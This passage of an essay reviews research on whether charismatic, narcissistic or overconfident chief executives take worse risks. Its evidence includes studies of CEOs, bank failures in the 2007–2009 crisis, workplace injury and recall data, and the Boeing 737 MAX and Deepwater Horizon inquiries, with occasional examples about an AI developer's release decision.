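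The analysts also agreed with one another more, which can give investors false confidence. Ten opinions are worth ten only if their errors are independent. When the errors all have the same variance and any two of them correlate at ρ, n opinions carry as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors of ten analysts have a correlation of 0.5, their combined opinion is worth about as much as that of 1.8 independent analysts. An investor who consults ten analysts who were all impressed by the same letter may therefore learn only about as much as she would from two independent ones.

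Over the following year, analysts made larger errors in forecasting the earnings of companies with charismatic letters, although the results only partly supported this prediction. More skilled analysts were less prone to the errors. The researchers think analysts were charmed into neglecting other information. That may be partly right, but one would expect charm to make forecasts too high, and some were too low. Another possible explanation is that a new leader who attacks the status quo may be planning to change a great deal, which would make earnings harder to predict however she wrote about it. Letters and results alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

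### Keeping the chief executive

Jacquart and Antonakis thought that observers judge a leader by the organisation's results and by how closely the leader resembles their idea of a leader. They predicted that this resemblance would matter most when the results were unclear.

In the experiment, 717 American participants each watched one of six versions of a four-minute television report, with actors, about an invented company called BlueTech. The share price had risen by 8 per cent, fallen by 8 per cent or stayed almost flat, and analysts gave matching advice to buy, sell or hold. The chief executive's statement contained either six charismatic techniques or none, in the same number of words. Participants then imagined they were on the board and voted on whether to keep the chief executive. The table gives the proportion who voted to do so.

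| Share price | Uncharismatic chief executive | Charismatic chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by 8 per cent | 16% | 53% |
| Almost flat | 24% | 74% |
| Rose by 8 per cent | 70% | 96% |

Charisma helped most when the share price was flat, as the researchers had predicted, but it helped more in the other cases than they had expected. A charismatic leader with flat results did about as well as an uncharismatic one with good results, and just over half of the participants would have kept a charismatic leader whose company was clearly struggling.

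Participants also divided an imaginary $1,000 between BlueTech shares and safe government debt. When BlueTech's results were unclear, they invested about $203 in the company under the uncharismatic leader and $306 under the charismatic one. When its results were bad, the amounts were $132 and $228. When its results were good, charisma made no difference to how much they invested.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of rhetoric, because in the charismatic versions the news anchor and a former employee also described the leader more favourably. Praise from a former colleague gives a director some reason to think better of a candidate. Real directors also know more than the participants did and have to answer to shareholders. Jacquart and Antonakis reply that directors don't work with the chief executive day to day, and that much of what they see of her is staged.

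They found a similar pattern in real votes. An established economic model of American presidential elections, which uses growth, inflation and incumbency, correctly predicted the winner of the popular vote in 17 of the 24 elections from 1916 to 2008. Adding the difference between the two candidates' charisma counts raised that to 21. In the 13 elections that the economic model predicted would be close, the number of correct predictions rose from 6 to 10. But the typical error in the predicted vote share fell only from 2.85 to 2.70 percentage points. These results are weaker evidence than the experiment because the researchers had to estimate ten numbers from only 24 elections, although they checked their model by predicting each election from the others.

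A good safety record is often hard to interpret, as the gamble showed. Nobody has repeated the BlueTech experiment with safety records instead of share prices, but if directors reacted the same way, they would rely on the leader's manner when the record is least informative.

### After the awards

Fame can change how a leader spends her time and how much she can demand. In *Superstar CEOs* (2009), Malmendier and Tate studied what happened after American chief executives won prestigious awards from the business press.

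The winners' companies did worse after the award than before it. Some decline was likely anyway, because people tend to win awards after exceptionally good years, and part of an exceptionally good year is usually luck. If a company's results in one period correlate at 0.4 with its results in the next, a company two standard deviations above average in the first period will, on average, be only 0.8 standard deviations above in the second. Malmendier and Tate therefore compared the winners with similar chief executives who had not won, and found that the winners' companies still did worse.

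The winners' pay still rose, in absolute terms and relative to that of other executives at the same company. They took more seats on other companies' boards and wrote more books. Earnings management, which means adjusting accounts to make profits look the way executives want, also became more common. These effects were strongest in companies where shareholders had the least control over managers.

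An award measures fame, not charisma, and a humble leader can win one. The comparison also depends on how similar the two groups were, since the judges may have noticed things about the winners that were not in the researchers' data. But the increase in earnings management is worrying in a way that lower returns are not, because a leader who makes the quarterly figures look better than they are is already keeping unwelcome information from outsiders.

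### Charisma in a decision about risk

A board that hires a charismatic chief executive can reasonably hope for more effort from staff and easier access to money, and should probably expect to pay her more. None of these effects shows whether she will make sound risk decisions. The studies measured profits, pay, share prices, forecasts, votes and letters, but none recorded how leaders responded to warnings.

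Charisma could help a careful leader. Investors dislike delays, but a chief executive who can make them believe in a distant goal may persuade them to wait, where a humble but less impressive colleague might fail. Money she raises by inspiring investors could pay for another three months of tests, but it could equally pay for a larger system and a faster release.

The greater worry is that employees who have taken up the leader's mission as their own may find it harder to say that the product isn't ready, because the doubt would seem disloyal to the group as well as to her. Or they may speak up sooner, if the mission is to protect patients and they can see that a monitor is faulty. Researchers could easily adapt the experiment with the fundraising letters to test this, by printing the wrong return address on the letters and counting how many workers in each group stopped to report it.

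## Do narcissistic or overconfident leaders take worse risks?

A narcissistic leader wants admiration, while an overconfident one overestimates her prospects. People often use the two terms interchangeably. Researchers have linked both traits to bigger business risks. The best evidence that the risks were also worse comes from American banks in the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

### Wanting admiration and misjudging the odds

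Suppose the leader with the odd test results faces the same stakes as in the earlier gamble. A successful release gains 10 and a disaster loses 1,000, so she should go ahead only if the chance of disaster is below about 1 per cent. Before the tests, a fair estimate was 0.5 per cent. The odd results are ten times as likely to appear if the release would end in disaster as if it would be safe. By Bayes' rule:

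odds of disaster after the tests = odds before the tests × 10

The chance of disaster is now about 4.8 per cent, and she should wait.

An overconfident leader might start from 0.05 per cent because she trusts her engineers too much. The same results would then raise her estimate only to 0.5 per cent. Or she might start from the right figure but discount the results, treating them as only one and a half times as likely before a disaster as otherwise, and reach about 0.75 per cent. Either way, she releases the system and sincerely thinks she was right to.

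A narcissistic leader may accept the figure of 4.8 per cent and still want to go ahead, because a launch would bring her admiration and a delay would bring her little. The release can look attractive if she values admiration enough and most of the loss would fall on other people. Better evidence could correct an overconfident leader's estimate of the risk, provided she believed it, but it would not change what a narcissistic leader wants.

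Narcissism and overconfidence can also overlap. A leader with an inflated view of herself may assume she can fix whatever goes wrong, or may take a tester's warning as personal criticism.

### Bigger bets, same average

In a 2007 study of computer companies, Chatterjee and Hambrick looked for signs that narcissistic leaders seek attention through their decisions. Companies whose chief executives scored higher on the study's narcissism index changed strategy more often and made larger and more frequent acquisitions, according to Penn State's announcement, *New study measures narcissistic CEOs' effect on corporate strategy, performance* (2007). Buying a rival is more likely to get a chief executive into the news than improving an existing product.

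These moves fit the earlier finding that such companies had bigger wins and bigger losses but about the same average performance. *It's all about me* limits the finding about the average to the industries it studied, which matters for catastrophic risk. A software company may gain as much from a bold bet as it could lose, so bolder bets can make its results vary more without changing the average. If a company can gain at most 10 but lose up to 1,000, bolder bets would probably lower the average too.

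### Praise and recent results

In *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking*, Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011) found that whether narcissistic chief executives took more risk depended on what had happened recently, which suggests that they don't simply like risk. The study looked at how chief executives respond to "capability cues", signals that a leader might take as evidence of her general ability. A good year is one such cue, even if it was due to luck, and so is a flattering article, even if a press officer arranged it.

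Their first sample covered 152 chief executives of computer companies between 1992 and 2006. The researchers added up each company's yearly spending on research, equipment and acquisitions, and compared it with the previous year's results and press coverage. Two people rated each article that evaluated the chief executive on a scale from −2 (very critical) to 2 (entirely favourable).

Companies generally spent more after a good year. The less narcissistic chief executives raised spending sharply after good years and cut back after bad ones, while the highly narcissistic ones changed their spending less. Favourable articles, however, went with much higher spending by narcissistic leaders but had little effect on the others. Awards made no clear difference, although only 48 of the 542 yearly observations followed one.

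The second sample was 131 large acquisitions. Buyers normally pay a premium over the target's market price, and a high premium is risky because the buyer has to earn it back. Without recent praise, both groups of chief executives paid premiums of just under 30 per cent. After one highly favourable article, the less narcissistic leaders paid 35 per cent and the highly narcissistic ones paid 43 per cent. On a $1 billion target, that adds roughly $70 million for the first group and $140 million for the second. But in this sample the two groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to recent results.

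Narcissism on its own predicted neither spending nor premiums. Chatterjee and Hambrick found little evidence that narcissists are extreme risk takers in general. A board that hires a narcissistic leader may therefore see no unusual risk-taking until the press starts to praise her.

The less narcissistic leaders may not have handled risk better, either. They became bolder after a good year, but a good year is very weak evidence about the chance of a rare disaster. After five uneventful releases, a leader who learns from her results may relax her standards, while a narcissistic one carries on as before. But the narcissistic leader would also be slower to react to a bad year, which might contain a real warning. Chatterjee and Hambrick studied what prompted each group to take risks. They did not examine whether the spending paid off, so we can't tell from their results which group took worse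 risks.

They also couldn't test how narcissists respond to criticism, because fewer than 2 per cent of the yearly press scores were negative. They suggested that a narcissistic leader might take a dramatic risk to prove her critics wrong. If so, a public campaign to make such a leader slow down could have the opposite effect.

### Steering the board

Directors are supposed to question a chief executive's plans, but they rely on her for much of what they know. *How narcissistic CEOs steer boardroom conversations toward risk-taking* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study by Christopher Tuggle and three colleagues of how narcissistic chief executives use that advantage. The researchers obtained transcripts of board meetings held between 1994 and 2015 at 88 listed American companies, which had 197 chief executives over that period. They then used software to score how positive or negative the directors'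 discussions of risk-taking were.

Boards discussed risk more positively under narcissistic chief executives, especially those who also chaired the board. Boards that discussed risk more positively went on to approve more spending on risky ventures. A chair can set the agenda, decide who speaks and influence where the meeting takes place, so she can make the discussion more positive without lying to the directors. If she gives forty minutes to the market for a new system and five to its test results, they will hear mostly good news.

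The transcripts are valuable because researchers seldom see the discussions through which a leader's traits might affect a company's decisions. But discussions may also be positive because the ventures are promising, and narcissistic people may be drawn to companies with exciting prospects. The software could not measure how deep or well informed a discussion was, so a board that examined a danger thoroughly and found good reasons to proceed could get the same score as one that never considered it.

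Since 2010, American rules have required listed companies to disclose how their board is led and explain why that arrangement suits them, according to the Strategic Management Society's *Understanding how CEO narcissism can shape risk taking*. Investors can therefore find out whether the chief executive also chairs the board, but companies are still allowed to give one person both jobs.

Adding independent directors may not help if the chief executive influences who is chosen. One of the researchers behind another study, by Zhu and Chen, wrote in Management Issues' *When CEO narcissism spreads to the board* that narcissistic chief executives try to choose new directors with personalities like their own, because they expect such people to view their future decisions favorably. A new director with no business ties to the company could count as independent but still share the chief executive's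 taste for bold moves.

### The costs and benefits of overconfidence

In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005), Malmendier and Tate identified overconfident chief executives by how long they kept their share options. Investment at these executives' companies depended more on how much cash the company had than it did at other companies. A chief executive who thinks her company's shares are worth $120 when they trade at $80 would see selling new shares as giving away $40 on each. She would therefore invest heavily when the company has cash and hold back when it would need to sell shares. Overconfidence can thus lead to too little investment as well as too much.

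In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), the same researchers found that overconfident chief executives were more likely to buy other companies, and that investors reacted worse when these executives announced a purchase. Investors react before anyone knows how the purchase will turn out, so their reaction is better evidence about the decision than later profits are, though investors can be wrong.

Chatterjee and Hambrick refuse to use the word "overconfidence" for such decisions. They argue that an observer can't call a leader's confidence excessive without knowing the odds of the particular decision she faced. Even if most acquisitions lose money for the buyer's shareholders, hers could be an exception. They also consider it unfair to wait for the result and call the decision overconfident only if it fails.

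Their objection is weaker against a pattern across many leaders, because leaders with unusual private knowledge should make unusually good purchases. It is hard to answer when the claim is that one particular leader is overconfident. Nobody knows the true chance that a new AI system will cause a disaster, so a leader is not overconfident merely because she is more optimistic than her critics.

Overconfidence can also be useful. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh, 2012) found that companies with overconfident chief executives invested more in innovation and obtained more patents, even for a given research budget. However, these companies had more volatile share returns, and they innovated more only in innovative industries.

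A manager's mistaken belief can help her company. Suppose a research project costs 10 and has a 20 per cent chance of bringing in 80. Its expected value is 0.2 × 80 − 10, or +6, but it fails four times out of five, so a manager who fears for her job may turn it down. An overconfident manager who puts the chance of success at 40 per cent will approve it. The company benefits from her decision on average and can lose only the 10 it spent.

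*CEO overconfidence and firm performance* (Miao, Coombs and colleagues, 2023) pooled earlier studies and found that, overall, companies with more overconfident CEOs tended to perform better. The link was stronger in cultures that value assertiveness and performance, and weaker in those that put the group first or try hard to avoid uncertainty. "Entrepreneurial orientation", a company's readiness to innovate, take risks and act before its rivals, partly accounted for the link.

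This positive average doesn't show that overconfident leaders make sound risk decisions. The manager who doubles her estimate of a project's success helps a company that has been too timid. If she made a similar error about the release, she would accept a bet that loses 40 on average, and her company would still look better than its cautious rivals in most years. Company performance also excludes most harm to outsiders.

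Part of the link may also come from how researchers measure overconfidence. The option measure works only after the share price has risen, so it tends to pick out leaders of companies that were already doing well and may keep doing well whatever their leaders believe. Studies that use other measures would not have this problem.

### Realistic self-assurance

A board that wants to avoid an overconfident leader doesn't have to choose an insecure one. Psychologists use the term "core self-evaluation" for a person's basic judgement of her own worth and competence. Someone with a high core self-evaluation is self-assured and recovers well from setbacks. In the study of 106 chief executives mentioned earlier, Resick and his colleagues distinguish this positive but realistic self-view from the inflated self-view of narcissistic and overconfident leaders.

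Raters scored each chief executive on 11 adjectives, such as "confident", "persistent" and "self-pitying", after reading about 7,000 words of her speeches, interviews and shareholder letters. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that leaders with high scores put more money into risky uses where many firms competed and conditions were stable. They were more likely to depart from their industry's usual strategy when conditions were unstable, and stayed closer to their rivals when conditions were stable. The market's growth rate made no difference.

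These leaders took different risks in different settings, so they seem to have paid attention to their surroundings. This fits the researchers' description of them as realistic. But none of the 11 adjectives is about accuracy, and an overconfident leader could score highly for being "confident" and "optimistic". A direct test of realism would compare what leaders predicted with what happened. A leader could also adjust well to competitors and still ignore a tester's warning about her product.

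### Banks before and after the crash

The financial crisis is the best test of these traits under a rare, severe shock. It hit many banks at about the same time, after years when risky lending was profitable. Researchers could compare what each bank had done beforehand with the public record of which banks failed. The crisis harmed depositors, borrowers and taxpayers as well as the banks.

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *CEO overconfidence and financial crisis*, studied listed American banks from 1994 to 2009, which included the crisis that began in Russia in 1998. They counted a chief executive as overconfident if, at least twice, she kept options when the share price was more than double the exercise price. The label applied from the first time she did so.

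Outside the crisis years, banks with overconfident chief executives increased their lending by about 15 per cent a year, compared with about 10.4 per cent at other banks, according to a summary by Lin (2016), one of the researchers. The gap was wider for real estate loans, which grew by about 18 per cent a year at banks with overconfident chief executives and 6.6 per cent at the others. At those rates, real estate lending would grow over five years by about 130 per cent in the first group and 38 per cent in the second.

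Their leverage (how much they relied on borrowed money) also grew faster. Suppose a bank has lent $100, of which $90 is borrowed and $10 is its own. If it loses $6 on bad loans, it still has $4 of its own. A bank with only $5 of its own would be insolvent after the same loss. Banks with overconfident leaders were more at risk of insolvency because they relied more on debt and more of their loans went bad. As their losses mounted, some depositors withdrew money, and banks that had to sell assets quickly got poor prices for them.

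During the crisis years, 10.37 per cent of banks with overconfident leaders failed, compared with 4.17 per cent of the others. These banks were about two and a half times as likely to fail, although nearly nine in ten survived. Changes of chief executive were also more common at them, at 25.93 per cent against 15.83 per cent. Judged only on lending growth before the crisis, the overconfident leaders could easily have seemed the better bankers.

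Lin points out that a chief executive may behave this way even if she dislikes risk, because she believes the loans are safe. Incentives that punish failure work badly on someone who does not expect to fail, so owning a stake in the bank would not restrain her. The researchers identified overconfident leaders by how much of their own wealth they kept tied to the bank's shares.

The link between overconfidence and failure could have other causes. A bank's share price may double when it lends aggressively during a boom, and its chief executive can meet the researchers' definition of overconfidence only after such a rise. Another possible cause is a lasting risk culture that leads some banks to hire overconfident chief executives. Lin infers this because banks that had such chief executives in 1997 were also likely to have them before the 2007 crisis, despite heavy losses in 1998. If Lin is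 right, replacing the chief executive without changing the culture might not have made a bank much safer.

Silipo, Verga and Hlebik (2017) found a conflicting result when they measured confidence by loss provisions, the money a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad. Before 2007, lending, leverage and risk-taking grew more at banks with middling confidence than at overconfident ones, and the middling banks suffered the greatest losses in the crash. Loss provisions and share options may measure different things, since one concerns a bank's loans and the other its leader's wealth. But the result is a reason to doubt that a few unusually overconfident people caused the crisis. A general rise in confidence among ordinary bankers may have done more harm, and a board can't prevent that by rejecting extreme candidates.

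Rules and supervision seem to reduce the risks that overconfident leaders take. *Déjà Vu*, a study of mortgage lending after the crisis, found that banks with overconfident chief executives were still more likely to approve loans to risky borrowers. The effect was larger at banks with powerful chief executives and weak governance, but stricter regulation and closer monitoring had reduced it.

Narcissism had a similar association with risk before the banking collapse of September 2008. Buyl, Boone and Wade (2019), in *CEO narcissism, risk-taking, and resilience*, examined 92 chief executives of American commercial banks, using data from 2006 to 2014, and found that the more narcissistic the chief executive, the riskier the bank's policies before the collapse. Tilburg University's *Narcissistic CEOs at American banks took great risks* (2017) adds that banks with more narcissistic chief executives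 put more money into risky derivatives and holdings kept off the balance sheet, mortgage-backed securities among them.

The link was stronger where the chief executive's pay included share options that encouraged risk. Options can do this because their holder gains as the share price rises but loses nothing more once it falls below the exercise price. Knowledgeable outside directors weakened the link. A board may therefore be able to limit what a narcissistic leader does, even if it can't change her character, as long as she hasn't filled the board with people like herself.

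After the collapse, banks that had been run by narcissistic leaders took longer to return to their earlier performance. Their riskier policies explained part of the delay, and the researchers think these banks had used up the resources they needed to recover. The effect was weaker at banks that received government capital under the rescue programme TARP, which supports that explanation. This money arrived after the banks had taken the risks, so taxpayers helped to repair the damage. Tilburg University's account, which says that TARP in effect financed the narcissists' risky strategies, is less accurate.

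Speed of recovery only measures harm that a bank survives, so it doesn't cover disasters that nobody can repair. The two studies also covered many banks but very few shocks. Banks that had lent heavily against property did badly partly because the trouble started in property, and a different crisis might have hurt different banks. But the faster growth in lending and leverage was visible beforehand, so the case against these leaders does not depend entirely on hindsight.

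### Good works and harm to outsiders

A narcissistic leader may also do things that benefit people outside the company. *CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Ozgen, Sim and colleagues, 2026) combined 420 earlier studies of chief executives and companies' conduct towards society. It found that narcissism was associated with both more responsible and more irresponsible conduct. If anything, companies that did more good also tended to do more harm.

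A wish for admiration could explain both results. Charitable gifts and public commitments attract praise, and so do bold ventures that sometimes hurt people. The leader of an AI developer might be praised for announcing a large fund for safety research, but not for quietly paying for three more weeks of tests. A board that judged her concern for outsiders by her announcements would overlook her decision about the tests, which mattered more.

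A company's prominence might produce the same pattern even if its leader's character had no effect. The good works of famous companies tend to be well publicised, and journalists are quicker to report their misconduct. If a company's fame centres on its chief executive, its press releases may also name her far more often than her colleagues, which would raise her score on the usual narcissism index. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing equally prominent companies and using records that don't depend on press attention, such as accident reports, to measure harm.

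## What do accidents and safety records show?

Researchers have compared companies' records of workplace injuries and product recalls to find out whether a chief executive's traits affect physical harm as well as financial losses. Only a few such studies exist, and the two on overconfidence contradict each other. There seems to be no comparable work on transport accidents. Official inquiries into disasters show more clearly how warnings get lost, but they contain little about personality.

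### Injuries at work

Much of the research uses records from the American workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which used to collect injury reports from about 80,000 private workplaces a year. Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues (2025), in *Leading safely*, explain that researchers can use only the years from 2002 to 2011, because OSHA changed its reporting standards in 2002 and ended the programme in 2012. The usual measure is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers:

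injury rate = cases × 200,000 / hours worked

The average rate in Zhang and colleagues' sample was 7.7 injuries or illnesses per 200,000 hours, which is how much 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. An average workplace there had about 280 employees who each worked 1,927 hours a year, so it would have about 21 injuries or illnesses a year at that rate. Because these events are so common, researchers have enough data to detect a modest difference between companies.

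In *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?*, Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2023) found higher injury rates at companies with overconfident chief executives. The researchers attribute this to heavier workloads and a poor safety culture. The link was stronger where headquarters made more of the decisions and where more employees left each year. It was weaker where unions or corporate governance were strong.

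Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2018), in *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents*, found the opposite. Using share options to identify overconfident CEOs between 1992 and 2015, they found about 2.4 per cent fewer accidents at these CEOs' companies, and 4.4 per cent fewer in accident-prone industries. They reasoned that overconfident leaders overspend on research and equipment, and that new machines are usually safer. The difference appeared only at companies short of cash, where other leaders would presumably have cut investment.

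Both findings could be right, because the studies measured different things. Companies in Banerjee and colleagues' data averaged only 0.22 accidents a year, so these accidents were evidently much rarer than the injuries in OSHA's records. An overconfident leader might buy a safer machine and then make people work overtime on it. But *Safety First!* is a working paper, and its figures are inconsistent. For companies short of internal funds, it reports a reduction in accidents of 14 percentage points in the introduction but 2.89 per cent in the results section. Chen and colleagues' finding, published in a peer-reviewed journal, seems somewhat more trustworthy.

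The two papers agree that a leader's overconfidence mattered less where strong unions limited her freedom to act. Strong unions reduced the harm associated with overconfident leaders in one paper and the benefit in the other.

Caution also seems to matter. *Better safe than sorry* (Qian, Balaji and colleagues, 2024) found that S&P 500 companies whose chief executives focused on avoiding losses and harm had fewer injuries than those whose chief executives focused on gains. The researchers argue that leaders who pursue gains impose more aggressive workloads. However, the advantage shrank after financial analysts downgraded a company, perhaps because its leader then worried more about letting down shareholders. A cautious leader therefore may not worry about the loss that matters most to outsiders.

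There is less evidence on humility. Zhang and colleagues cite research linking humble chief executives to ethical practices and suggest that better safety could follow, but they did not test this prediction.

In *Are employees safer when the CEO looks greedy?*, O'Sullivan, Zolotoy and colleagues (2024) found that, surprisingly, companies whose chief executives seemed greedy had safer workplaces. They think this is because such leaders know they would be judged harshly after an accident. The link was weaker where the chief executive had some protection from other people's reactions, which supports this explanation. If they are right, a leader may protect her employees out of concern for her own reputation, which would do less to prevent harm that nobody could trace back to her.

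### Experience and power

Some of the largest differences in injury rates involve a leader's background rather than a trait. In Claims Journal (2026), researchers describe tracing where American chief executives had lived between the ages of 5 and 15. They counted executives as having had an early traumatic experience if they were among the tenth whose home counties had suffered the most economic damage from natural disasters. These leaders' companies reported about 24 per cent fewer injuries than comparable companies, and differences in risk aversion did not explain the gap.

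Concordia University's *CEOs who have lived through natural disasters tend to prioritize safer workplaces* adds that the study covered more than 500 chief executives and found a stronger link among powerful ones. Michel Magnan, one of the researchers, suggests that a powerful leader who cares about safety can pay for it despite pressure from the board. Safety+Health's *Powerful CEOs seem to be better positioned to foster safe workplaces* reports that researchers in Finland similarly found fewer injuries at companies where the chief executive also held another role, such as chairing the board. In the study of boardroom transcripts described earlier, discussions of risk under narcissistic leaders were more favourable when the leader held such a double role. Together, these findings may mean that power lets leaders do more of what they already wanted to do.

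Zhang and colleagues classed chief executives as generalists if they had worked in more positions, companies and industries than most, had run another company, or had worked for a conglomerate. Injury rates were 12.72 per cent lower under generalists, which would mean between two and three fewer cases a year at an average workplace.

The methods behind these percentages leave room for doubt. Zhang and colleagues' basic equation adjusts for industry and year but not for lasting differences between companies, so the same result would appear if well-run companies attracted experienced leaders. Several teams have also tested different attributes of chief executives on the same ten years of OSHA data, so some of the links may be due to chance.

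The records could also be misleading, because companies report their own injuries and an employee who fears her boss may not report a sprained back. A leader who discourages bad news could therefore have a better safety record than one who welcomes it.

### Product recalls

Product recalls are one measure of danger to customers. Researchers have linked narcissistic chief executives to more product-harm crises, but also to more new products, which create more chances for a crisis. In *When narcissistic CEOs meet power*, Byun and Al-Shammari (2021) examined recalls of packaged consumer goods between 2006 and 2013. The link between narcissism and recalls depended on whether the chief executive's power came from her position or from owning shares. Companies with young narcissistic chief executives were more likely to have recalls than those with older ones.

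Recall counts can mislead because a recall can be the result of a good decision. If two companies discover the same fault and only one recalls the product, the responsible company will have the worse record. How quickly a company recalls a product also matters, and *The Politics of Product Safety*, a paper on executives' political views and medical recalls, covers both the number of recalls and their speed.

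The best-known study of chief executives and recalls, *Throwing caution to the wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015), is about pay, not personality. Wowak and colleagues argued that share options make chief executives less careful. From 2004 to 2011, they followed 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the American Food and Drug Administration. A company was more likely to have a recall in a given year if options had made up more of its chief executive's pay over the previous two years.

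*Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015), the university's account of the study, reports that the link was weaker for chief executives who had been in the job longer and almost absent for founders. Adam Wowak, the lead author, thought founders might care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. Many founders may also own so many shares already that a few more options hardly change their incentives. The study did not compare the safety of founder-led and other companies, so it doesn't show that founders are safer.

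A board can change an executive's pay more easily than their character. Wowak pointed out that an executive who owns shares loses money when a risky decision goes wrong, unlike one who holds only options. But having their own money at stake did not restrain the overconfident bankers described earlier.

### Supervisors, senior managers and doctors

There is more research on managers below the chief executive, and it helps explain how a chief executive could affect safety. EHS Journal's *New Research* describes a study by Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr (2016) with data from 2,714 employees. The questions covered what chief executives did, such as whether they gave safety staff the power they needed. The chief executive's behaviour was linked to injuries only indirectly, through the top team, the organisation's attitude to safety and the supervisors. A chief executive who cares about safety may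 have little effect on injuries if any of the managers below her does not pass the message on.

Sharon Clarke's meta-analysis *Safety Leadership* (2013) found that employees with inspiring leaders were more likely to volunteer to help with safety, for example by raising concerns. Employees were more likely to follow the rules when managers practiced active monitoring, which means looking for mistakes and correcting them early. Clarke concluded that a combination of the two styles was best. A larger meta-analysis by Lyubykh and colleagues (2022) found that leaders' attention to the task itself mattered most for safety.

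This suggests that charisma alone is not enough, which fits the finding that highly charismatic leaders seem to neglect operational work. But Clarke studied people's behavior, mostly as reported by them or their colleagues, rather than injuries. Most of the leaders were supervisors, who can see a missing guard rail for themselves, while a chief executive usually has to hear about it from someone else.

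For *Safety Intelligence* (2014), Laura Fruhen and her colleagues asked 76 people who reported directly to chief executives of European air traffic organisations what would help a chief executive to improve safety. They also interviewed nine senior managers. Respondents emphasised social competence and knowledge of safety, and mentioned personality less often. These are the opinions of people who knew the work well, but the researchers did not check whether organisations whose chief executives had these qualities had fewer accidents.

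Amanda Goodall's *Physician-Leaders and Hospital Performance* (2011) also examined expertise. Among about 300 highly ranked American hospitals in three specialties, those led by doctors had quality scores about 25 per cent higher than those led by other managers. Doctors may better understand what their staff need, or more easily tell a serious complaint from a trivial one. However, excellent hospitals may also find it easier to attract eminent doctors as leaders. The scores also partly measured a hospital's reputation among doctors, who might favour hospitals led by other doctors. Goodall presented the result as an association.

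### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In each case a faulty sensor indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and software called MCAS kept pushing the nose down. The transportation committee of the US House investigated for eighteen months. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

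The investigators found that Boeing employees had noticed important parts of the problem years earlier. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off the system, and Boeing kept a design in which it could.

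Some of the employees who knew about the simulator test also represented the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, inside Boeing. The FAA relied on them to check parts of the company's work, but they did not tell the agency about the result.

Other warnings were about the factory that made the planes, not the software. In the summer of 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager there, urged the head of the 737 programme to stop production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive, and later to the board, but production continued. The committee did not establish that factory mistakes caused either crash, but his case shows that a worried employee could reach the top of the company without getting the decision he wanted.

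After the first crash, staff at the regulator, the FAA, estimated that the fleet could have fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened about three months after that estimate.

The committee organised its findings under five themes: production pressure, faulty technical assumptions, a "culture of concealment", the divided loyalties of employees who represented the FAA, and Boeing's influence over its regulator. None of these themes is about a leader's personality or pay, though the committee did hold senior managers responsible for the pressure to keep costs down and avoid delays. Boeing responded that it had made mistakes, learned hard lessons from the accidents and changed the company.

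The board had weaknesses too. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a shareholder lawsuit against Boeing's directors to proceed. At that stage the judge had to accept the shareholders' factual claims, including that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular procedure for discussing it. If those claims were true, the directors would have heard about safety mainly when the chief executive chose to raise it.

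### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst out of a well in the Gulf of Mexico, and the resulting explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven people. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig and Halliburton supplied the cement that should have sealed the well. A national commission appointed by President Obama published its findings in *Deep Water* (2011).

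Each company had information that the others needed. In February, Halliburton's laboratory found that a similar cement mixture was unstable. It sent BP the data in March without pointing out the problem, and there is no sign that anyone at BP noticed. Transocean had narrowly avoided a blowout in the North Sea four months before the disaster. The company wrote up the lessons, but the Deepwater Horizon's crew never received them.

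The last warning came on the day of the accident. The crew checked the seal by reducing the pressure in the well and watching whether it rose again. Pressure in the drill pipe climbed to 1,400 pounds per square inch, when it should have stayed at zero. According to BP's men on the rig, an experienced member of Transocean's crew explained this as a harmless effect of the heavy fluid in the well. The crew repeated the test on a different pipe, got the reading they wanted and went ahead without establishing what had caused the first one.

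Senior managers from BP and Transocean were on the rig that afternoon, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. Their tour passed through the drilling cabin while the crew were discussing the test. *Management Walk-Arounds* (2011), by the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, found that the managers asked about hazards such as slips and falls but did not check how the crew were controlling the well, even though they cared about safety and the evidence of danger was a few feet away.

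The commission traced most of the mistakes to "a failure of management". It called the root causes systemic and rejected the idea that a few rogue individuals were to blame. It did not single out executives' pay or character. The well was more than $58 million over budget and about six weeks late, and many of the risky decisions saved time and money. But the commission did not claim that the people who made those decisions had knowingly put money before safety.

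It also blamed regulation. The Minerals Management Service, the agency responsible for safety, also collected revenue from the industry it regulated and had too few people with the necessary expertise. Its rules did not require the pressure test that the crew misread.

The rig's good injury record matters because much of the research on chief executives uses injuries as a measure. Precautions such as gloves and handrails prevent many injuries but have no effect on a badly sealed well. After an explosion killed fifteen people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, former Secretary of State James Baker led an independent panel on safety at BP's refineries. The panel reported in 2007, three years before the managers' visit to the rig, that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its refineries were safe from major accidents.

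Neither inquiry set out to test whether the leaders' traits mattered. The investigators had emails, design documents and witnesses, but no personality measures and no comparison group of companies that received similar warnings and avoided disaster. The lack of findings about personality is therefore weak evidence that it had no effect. There is stronger evidence that replacing one person would not have been enough, because the inquiries found mistakes by many people in separate organisations.

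### What reliable organisations ask of leaders

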